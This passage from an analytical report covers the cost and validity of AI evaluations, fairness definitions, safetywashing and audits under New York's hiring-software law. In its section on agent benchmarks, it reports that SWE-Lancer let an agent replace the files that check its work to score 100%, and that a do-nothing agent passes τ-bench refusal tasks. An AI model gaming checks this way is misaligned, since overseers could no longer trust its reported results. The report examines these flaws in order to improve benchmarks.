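*PACE* seems to get around the limit on shrinking agent benchmarks by forecasting agents' scores instead of measuring them. Song and colleagues fitted it to 14 models, and somebody first had to pay for full agent tests of those models. It picks the better of two models about 85% of the time, but its forecast could easily be wrong for a new model that is unusually good or bad at long tasks. It also can't show what an agent does during a task. When Kapoor and colleagues searched HAL's logs, they found agents booking flights with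 the wrong credit card, which no set of static questions would have shown.

Testers could also avoid paying for the same results twice by sharing them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format for evaluation results and software that converts existing records into it. A public repository in this format covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format records who ran a test and with what settings, because scores are hard to reuse without that information. For example, different testers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on MMLU because they ran the test with different software.

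Reusing each expensive result once would halve the cost of testing. Hugging Face claims this would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined, which seems too strong because Ndzomga's filter alone can cut costs by more than half. Reuse also does little for pre-deployment evaluation, because nobody has results for an unreleased model and its developer has to run the tests. Shared records can still make those tests cheaper, since most of the methods above use past results.

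### People and time

None of these methods reduces the work needed to create a benchmark. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to break its replication into small requirements that a grader could mark as pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these requirements in total, and each paper took several weeks. If each paper took one person three weeks, all 20 would take more than a year of work.

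Grading can be just as slow. A human expert took tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper. At 20 hours per attempt and an assumed $100 an hour, grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers would cost $40,000, as much as the whole of HAL, so hardly anyone would run PaperBench without automated grading. The AI grader costs $66 a paper and agrees with the experts fairly well, though not perfectly.

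Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had to throw out results they had already paid for after finding that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark it was being tested on.

Agent evaluations are also slow. HAL's software spreads tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut some evaluations from weeks to hours. It also cut the work of setting up a benchmark, which could previously take one person a week. Faster models would help only partly, because agents spend a lot of time waiting for websites and other software to respond. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) puts this waiting at about 34% of evaluation time on one benchmark and 41% on another. On the second, even an infinitely fast model would speed up the evaluation by a factor of less than two and a half.

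Studies with people are the most expensive kind of evaluation here, and more computers can't speed them up. By early 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, raising the concern that they could help a novice make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked without guidance in a real laboratory on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

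Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. People with the models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Because only nine people completed all three core tasks, the estimate of the overall effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

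The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Someone who helped run the trial wrote the post, and thinks the main barrier to running more is a shortage of talent, especially people who are good at operations, rather than cost. As evidence, the post cites two biology benchmarks that cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create, so the trial's cost was within the range of tests that developers already use.

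The author has a stake in this argument, since the post also advertises jobs at the organisation that ran the trial. Talent and cost are hard to separate, because much of the budget for a study like this presumably goes on staff. The point about time is more convincing. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

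### Who finds the price too high

For a large developer, the computing cost of these tests is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, which Hugging Face puts at $50 million to $100 million. HAL's $4,400 per model is less than 0.01% of that. Running every task eight times would cost about $36,000 per model, still less than 0.1%. The biology trial would cost 2–4% as much as training, and several companies could share that cost because the same trial can test several models.

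The strongest objection is that developers test many versions of a model while they build it, and Hugging Face cites research showing that testing every saved checkpoint can cost more than training the model. Running all of HAL's benchmarks eight times on each of 100 versions would cost about $3.6 million, or 4–7% of the training cost, which is enough for a manager to notice. But a developer could use short tests for most versions and save the full set for the few it might release, so cost alone is a weak excuse for not testing the final model.

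Staff time and delay are better explanations. At Meta, the data analysis agent goes through tens of thousands of evaluation runs, and a single run of its main benchmark takes about three hours. She and Lin's most accurate method picks each question based on the agent's earlier answers. The team instead adopted a fixed set of questions, which was slightly less accurate but easier to operate. This is only one team, but it was willing to give up some accuracy to save its engineers trouble. Delay matters most when a test can't run in parallel. A company can rent more machines to finish a benchmark overnight, but it can't shorten eight weeks of laboratory work that way. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. This avoids delaying launches, but some models would be released before the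 trial that covers them is finished. According to the post, this is acceptable only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models that anyone can download.

Small firms are in a different position. In an undated letter, *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, the AI educator Andrew Ng describes a developer who tests 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 examples each. At a cent per example, that costs $200. Ng writes that on many of his projects, development cost almost nothing until evaluation began. Testing agents costs much more. Testing 20 ideas a day on only 50 tasks each would cost $3,260 at GPT-6 Astra's average price per task in the Artificial Analysis index. With GPT-5.6 Luna it would cost $180, but the results would only be useful if the firm planned to build its product on Luna.

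A firm in that position will probably test fewer ideas on fewer tasks, and check for harms only if it has money left. Cheaper testing methods could help considerably, but most need records of past runs on the same tasks, which a firm with a new product doesn't have. Asgari and colleagues' method needs only the task descriptions, so it may suit small firms best.

Cost limits outside researchers most when they want to test the newest models thoroughly. A university group can afford $800 to run a typical agent on seven of HAL's benchmarks, but Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost more than $150,000. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier also points out that when prices fall, many more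 people get access to the same capabilities. If researchers waited until then to run their tests, any warning would come too late to help people prepare.

Private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken on some of this work, but Gundlach and colleagues note that they publish only part of their data. Public projects need funders. HAL is funded by charities and Princeton, and gets free model access from OpenAI and Google, two of the companies whose models it ranks. Nothing suggests that this support has affected the results, but either company could withdraw it after a bad score. HAL would then have to find the money elsewhere or stop testing that company's models.

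## Responsible AI frameworks that do not define what to measure

A developer with the money and motive to test a model still has to decide what to test for. Many look to a design framework, a set of principles and steps for building AI. These frameworks have names such as "trustworthy", "responsible" or "human-centred" AI, and most list goals such as fairness, transparency, safety and privacy. But nobody can test whether a system is fair until somebody decides what would count as unfair, and if the framework doesn't define this, whoever runs the test has to.

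### From a principle to a score

Social scientists have worked for decades on a similar problem, how to measure things like democracy and ideology that nobody can observe directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their methods to AI. The method separates four things that testers often treat as one. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces numbers, such as a scoring rule or instructions for human raters, and the measurements are those numbers.

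The main example is a test for text that demeans social groups. The tester first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. "Demeaning" is too vague to measure, so the tester turns to research on language for specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The definition is complete when the tester has listed the patterns and specified how to combine them, for example by adding up how often each one occurs in an answer.

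Next, the tester decides who will do the counting. Linguists are good at spotting the patterns, and members of the groups may notice things that linguists miss. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are probably cheapest but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples. The tester also has to choose which of the system's answers to score, because answers about cooking would show little about how the system discusses disability.

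Wallach and colleagues want several checks on the score's validity before anyone relies on it. People with disabilities might point out that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The tester can also compare the results with a separate measure of hostile language. If the two are nearly identical, the test is probably measuring hostility in general. Another check is to look at what happens when a company acts on the score, since a filter built on this test might block a disabled person who wants help writing about their own life.

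AI researchers often skip the second step and go straight from a word to an instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both rely on crowdworkers to apply a loose definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Two workers could disagree while both following the instructions, so the score mixes several definitions in unknown proportions.

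### One model, two verdicts on fairness

A missing definition can also reverse a test's result. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans for two groups of 100 applicants, and the model approves exactly the people who are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Approved applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Share of qualified applicants approved | 100% | 100% |
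| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 30% |

This model is perfectly fair if fairness means treating qualified people equally, but unfair if it means approving both groups at equal rates, because the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.5. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes a common rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least 0.8, which the model fails.

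Collecting more data won't settle the matter. Let b be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the model approves, and f the share of unqualified people it approves. The group's approval rate is

bt + (1 − b)f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is

(b₁ − b₂)(t − f)

where b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that are qualified. Here the gap is 0.3 × 1, or 30 percentage points. When the groups differ in b, the gap disappears only if t equals f, which would mean that qualified people have no better chance of a loan than unqualified people.

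To reach a ratio of 0.8, the bank could approve 48 people in group B, including 18 who aren't qualified. Some of them would probably default, which would hurt them as well as the bank. The bank could instead approve only 37 people in group A and turn away 23 who are qualified. Both options harm someone, so choosing between them involves values as well as statistics.

The choice also depends on what "qualified" means. A bank can't observe who will repay, so it uses a stand-in such as credit history. Suppose another 15 people in group B would repay but have no credit history. The model then approves only 30 of the 45 people in group B who would repay, but the bank's records still show that it approved 100% of the qualified ones. The approval rates would at least give someone a reason to look for the missing 15. The child-welfare system described earlier had a similar fault because it used family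 separation as a stand-in for violated rights.

If a framework requires a bank to be fair but doesn't define how to measure fairness, the same results can be judged fair or unfair, and the bank can choose the verdict after seeing them.

### What reviews of the frameworks found

Reviewers disagree on how many principles the frameworks share. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines. One review of 22 guidelines found three common principles, while another of 27 found ten. The difference is probably partly because some reviewers merge principles that others list separately.

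Even if frameworks used the same names for their principles, they would not necessarily agree on how to test them. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) screened 392 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and based its main findings on 34. The criteria and metrics were inconsistent even among papers that used similar methods in similar industries. The most common kind of proposal was conceptual, meaning it was untested or lacked details of how to carry it out. Fairness had several fully automated tests, but most other principles had few or none.

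In a larger review, Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and sorted the measures by eleven ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together accounted for about 90%. The other seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, shared the remaining 10% or so. Most measures assessed the model or its output, and only a quarter assessed how people interact with the system.

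Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and some of those criteria were too vague to apply, such as that a good explanation should be "sparse". Without a threshold, no score can count as a failure, which is one way that a test becomes a formality. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one part of a system to harm that a user later experienced. The link between these measures and the harms used to justify them is therefore mostly assumed. Companies may have better internal measures, which the review didn't cover.

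Human-centred AI has similar problems. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, found no consensus on what the term means and proposed a new framework of 26 attributes, from fairness to emotional intelligence. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a systematic review connected with the EU's AI Act, found no standard evaluation methods and few shared definitions. Researchers also used "human-centred" and "human-centric" interchangeably, although the review treats them as different approaches. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) reports that most existing methods cover isolated activities, such as explaining a model's output, and don't fit together across development.

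New frameworks don't necessarily make it clearer what to measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that researchers kept proposing definitions and properties to measure without building on earlier ones or connecting them. A developer who reads several such frameworks may still have to choose between different lists of properties.

There is also little evidence that human-centred methods work better than traditional ones. *Two Integration Pathways in Human-Centered Requirements Engineering* (2026) reviewed methods for deciding what software should do before building it. Researchers had evaluated only 39% of the proposed approaches, and only six studies compared a human-centred approach with a traditional one. The review covers software in general, but AI developers borrow from the same methods.

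**Value sensitive design** is more specific, and in theory it covers much of the work of turning a principle into a product. Designers work out who a system affects and which values are at stake, ask those people about their needs, and then build features that support the values. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2024) looked for this approach in health research from 2022 and 2023. Of the 819 articles their search returned, nine qualified, even though they accepted studies that used parts of the method without naming it. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two got as far as prototypes.

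One of the nine involved an app that tracks the location of people with dementia in Denmark. In workshops, people with dementia, their relatives and care staff helped shape the design and worked through conflicts between values such as safety and privacy. Several others found that people want to be able to trust the system. That is useful, but a developer can't test for trust without deciding what evidence would show that people trust the system for good reasons.

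The pattern seems to extend beyond health. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), in which the German research institute CAIS summarizes a review by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer, reports that many AI studies cite value sensitive design but don't carry out all three of its parts together.

### Do the frameworks' own tools work?

Developers often apply frameworks using tools such as checklists, workshop guides, documentation templates and software that calculates fairness metrics. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 of these tools. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of whether people found the tool easy to use, and few tested whether it changed the AI systems they later built.

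A usability study can show that engineers understand a form such as a dataset template, where developers record where their data came from and what it is suitable for. To learn whether the form reduces misuse of data, a researcher would need to measure misuse and compare projects that used the form with similar projects that didn't.

Berman and colleagues have built such tools themselves, so they have no obvious reason to disparage them. They suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that reviews the evidence on teaching programmes. Their study covers only public documents, and companies may have better private evidence, but a small firm choosing a tool can't see that evidence either.

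In one encouraging result mentioned by McCormack and Bendechache, students who used a toolkit called fairkit-learn found models with a better balance of fairness and accuracy than students who used two established toolkits. However, "fairness" here means whichever metrics the toolkit calculates. Other studies in their review found that practitioners struggled to turn real concerns about fairness into something a toolkit could measure.

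### When safety scores follow general ability

"Safe" is at least as vague as "fair", and a developer can benefit from the vagueness. A larger model may score better on a safety benchmark simply because it is better at answering questions. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting such gains in general capability as progress on safety.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general capability. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to combine these into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with how the capability score ranked them. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse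 of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
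| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. By that standard, the first three safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of general capability. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group.

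A single benchmark can contain both kinds of test. In half of BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In the other half, which serves mainly as a comparison, the text gives the answer. The first half has a correlation of −0.37 with capability, and the second has a correlation of 0.77. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has used the second half as a measure of safety.

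The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. If a model always states confidence c and is right with probability p, its expected Brier score is

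(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.10, which is much better because lower scores are better. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the calibration term.

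A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, that is good for users, and TruthfulQA scores should reflect it. But it is a mistake to credit the developer's safety work for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark valid. CrowS-Pairs has a low correlation, but it is one of the two stereotype benchmarks whose definitions Wallach and colleagues criticise.

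The "around half" figure also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do. As expected, scores on science questions track capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may differ for current ones. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which would keep the figures up to date and take little work for anyone who already has the scores.

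### How benchmark authors define their subject

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest check on benchmark validity so far. They searched more than 46,000 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks, which cover properties such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured the right thing, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

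A benchmark with a good definition can still measure badly if its questions are poorly chosen. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from whatever source was easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

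GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for its stated subject, but people also cite it as evidence of "logical reasoning", a much broader claim than the test supports. Models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same type, which suggests that some models had seen the original questions in training.

These figures depend on reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer examined 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that developers use for safety decisions.

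Some research standards have become stricter. Bean and colleagues published a checklist that starts with defining the subject and ends with justifying the test's validity. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to expect a clear statement of what a study measures, and warns that a benchmark's popularity doesn't make it valid. Both are voluntary, and they apply more to research papers than to the documents companies publish with a new model.

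### An agent that passes by doing nothing

τ-bench, one of the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tests whether an AI agent can handle customer service requests. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes bookings in line with a company's rules. Some requests break the rules, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right response is to refuse. The benchmark's software checks these cases by looking at whether the booking database stayed the same.

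Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 configurations of language models on the same 50 airline tasks. An agent that did nothing would have passed 19 of the tasks (38%), and at least seven configurations scored lower than that. GPT-5 passed 15 (30%) in a run that cost $53, so it must have failed at least four tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing. The overall score doesn't show these failures, which may be important because an agent that changes a booking it should have left alone can cost a customer money.

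It makes sense to include requests that an agent should refuse, but "left the database unchanged" is a poor definition of a correct refusal because an agent can meet it without reading the request or applying the rule. A tester could require the agent to tell the customer why it refused, or report scores on these requests separately from scores on other tasks. Separate scores would make it easy to spot an agent that does nothing, since it would get 100% on refusals and 0% on everything else.

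Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent benchmark can go wrong. An agent may be able to complete a task without the ability the task is meant to test, or the scoring may accept work that doesn't complete the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found each problem in seven. In SWE-Lancer, which tests programming, an agent could replace the files that check its work and score 100% without solving anything. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, weak checks raised the measured success rate by 31 percentage points.

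Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests agents on websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one part of the test, which made one agent's score on that part 28 points too low. For a safety test, this may be the more dangerous mistake, because a developer could think a model can't do something when it can.

Users have since repaired much of τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced a corrected version after finding contradictory airline rules and vague instructions, such as telling the agent to use "the credit card" for a customer with several. Princeton University's *Benchmark* describes a version cleaned by the leaderboard's own team, which keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The best agent scores 83% on it. According to the wiki page *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark's maintainers released their own corrected tasks in March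 2026 and marked the original version as outdated.

The cleaned version is probably more valid but less precise, since each of the 26 tasks is now worth almost four percentage points. Princeton removed tasks for reasons including wrong answer keys and impossible dates, but not because an agent could pass them by doing nothing, so some tasks with that flaw may remain.

Cost can't explain why this flaw went unnoticed. An agent that does nothing is about the cheapest agent to test, and its score would have revealed the flaw before anyone paid for a run.

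### Should there be one definition?

Definitions of fairness are inconsistent, but having an official body choose one definition and one test for it would be a mistake in many cases. Equal approval rates might suit a system that decides who sees a job advertisement, but they would be a bad rule for a system that refers patients for cancer tests if the disease is twice as common in one group. Equal referral rates would then mean missing cancers in that group or sending healthy people in the other for unnecessary tests.

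McCormack and Bendechache found in the literature that clinicians considered context essential when judging whether an AI system is fair, and that engineers, lawyers and users needed different degrees of transparency. Wallach and colleagues likewise argue that an instrument shown to be valid in one setting needs checking again in another. Thresholds also vary, since a failure rate that is acceptable for film recommendations could be disastrous for medication.

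This is a good argument against a universal metric, but a weaker one for having no definition at all. A standards body could define terms and leave the choice of metric open. For example, it could give "equal approval rates" and "equal treatment of the qualified" separate names and formulas, so that two banks reporting the same property would mean the same thing. Each bank would then state which one it uses and why. Shared formats for evaluation results would make these statements easier to compare, but testers would still have to write down their definitions.

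Fixed terms may not be enough, because laboratories can comply with a document while doing little of the testing it seems to call for, as the DNA software standard described earlier shows. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI both rely on self-assessment, according to McCormack and Bendechache, which leaves similar room to comply with little testing. A stronger rule would require developers to commit to a definition and a failing score before they run the test. The bank in the loan example could still choose equal treatment of qualified applicants as its definition, but it couldn't switch to that definition after failing on approval rates.

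Writing the definition down would also let other people challenge it. Someone who was refused a loan may not be able to check the bank's code, but they can argue about whether a missing credit history should count against them. Wallach and colleagues see this as a main advantage of separating the definition from the instrument, though they concede that getting AI researchers to work this way will take a lot of effort. Much of that effort would fall on developers, and some of them benefit from the current vagueness because they can't fail a test of fairness if they never define it.

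## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

In 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial AI systems. The law specifies one measure of bias, whereas most responsible AI frameworks leave the choice of measure open, and the calculation is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. Vague goals and computing costs therefore cannot explain why so few employers have published an audit.

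### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen candidates for jobs based in the city, including candidates for promotion. Some products score CVs, and others score personality or cognitive tests.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. DCWP's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) lists what employers must do before using such a tool. An independent auditor must have tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including where the data came from, how each group of applicants fared and how many applicants' sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether each tool,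 job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation.

None of these duties falls on the company that built the tool. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues explain in *Auditing Work* (2024) that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere. Most employers rent their hiring software, so the people with the legal duty usually can't see the training data or change the model. Some developers hire auditors voluntarily, presumably to attract customers.

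The audit also comes late. An employer needs one before using a tool, but the auditor is supposed to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. An employer new to the tool can rely on other employers' records, and the auditor can use test data if there are too few records. For most tools, then, the audit happens before one employer starts using the software but after others have used it to reject applicants. An early check by the developer could prevent some of those rejections, but the law doesn't require one.

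Local Law 144 also does not require anyone to act on the audit results. According to DCWP, the law allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit shows a large gap between groups, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, like the ratio of approval rates in the earlier loan example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 42 of the women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84.

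US regulators call the 0.8 rule of thumb the four-fifths rule, and have long treated a lower ratio as evidence of possible discrimination. The rule isn't a legal limit, because an employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify its methods and one with a higher ratio can still lose a lawsuit. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule or set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure.

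The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women, but not for age or disability. The first US settlement in a case over bias in a hiring algorithm, in 2023, involved software that rejected all older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have tested for that.

**Missing data** can change the result. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor reports the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose another 20 people applied for the same job without stating their sex, and 4 of them advanced. If all 20 were women, 46 of 120 women would have advanced, or about 38%, and the ratio would fall to 0.77.

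| The 20 applicants of unrecorded sex | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the law allows | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| All women, 4 advanced | 50 of 100 | 46 of 120 | 0.77 |
| All women, none advanced | 50 of 100 | 42 of 120 | 0.70 |
| All men, 4 advanced | 54 of 120 | 42 of 100 | 0.93 |

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a general formula. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom advanced, and x applicants are missing this information, the group's true selection rate lies between

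s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit would be correct if every applicant with missing demographic data belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit would be correct if they all belonged to it and advanced. Both cases are unlikely, but an auditor can't narrow the range by guessing people's sex or race from their names, because the city bans inferred data.

In the example with 200 applicants, a tool that gave men and women the same odds would still, by chance, produce a gap of eight or more people about a quarter of the time. The city sets no standard for statistical significance, but it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. This mostly hides results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

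Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published audit would show a ratio of 1, meaning no gap between the groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

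### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions is covered, but one that uses the same tool and gives the score 40% and an interview 60% probably isn't. Applicants can't see these weights, and they have no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

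Groves and colleagues trace the narrow definition partly to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. The city kept the condition, as industry groups wanted.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

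Even the 5% rate for audits probably overstates how often employers publish them. The researchers drew their sample at random from a list of 511 employers, including 14 that they already knew had published audits. A random draw would include about 11 of those 14, which is more than half of the 18 audits in the results. Without them, the rate would be about 2%. Most of the other employers on the list had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses, shops and other workplaces that hire in large numbers.

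A low rate of published audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use hiring software, or may have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. Only some of these would be violations, and the public can't tell them apart, so it can count the employers that comply but not how many of the rest should have. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

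Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it uses such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover the tool, so the law may not have required some of the published audits.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. This comparison overstates the gap, since a company can use such software to store applications and schedule interviews without using it to score anyone. Some of these companies may also have no jobs in the city. Still, probably more than 2% of them use the kind of tool that the city council meant to regulate.

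### What the published audits contain

By early November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

A year earlier, Wright and colleagues had found much better results, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The two findings are more compatible than they look. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would include at least one low ratio. So a typical tool may do well on most comparisons and badly on one or two, and some of the low figures will be due to chance.

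The larger problem is that many of the figures are weak evidence of how the tools treat people. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Using their formula, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share would be 28%.

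About one in six audit reports used test data, for which the city sets no requirements. In some of these audits, the auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random. This is an especially clear case of box-ticking, because random scores don't depend on race or sex. With enough applicants, every impact ratio will come out close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

The city lets an auditor pool results from several employers, as long as each one contributes its own data or is new to the tool. Audits from four large employers that used the same developer's tools appeared to contain results from the same analysis. Pooling could mask the effect of one employer's harsh cut-off by averaging its results with those of more lenient employers, and readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

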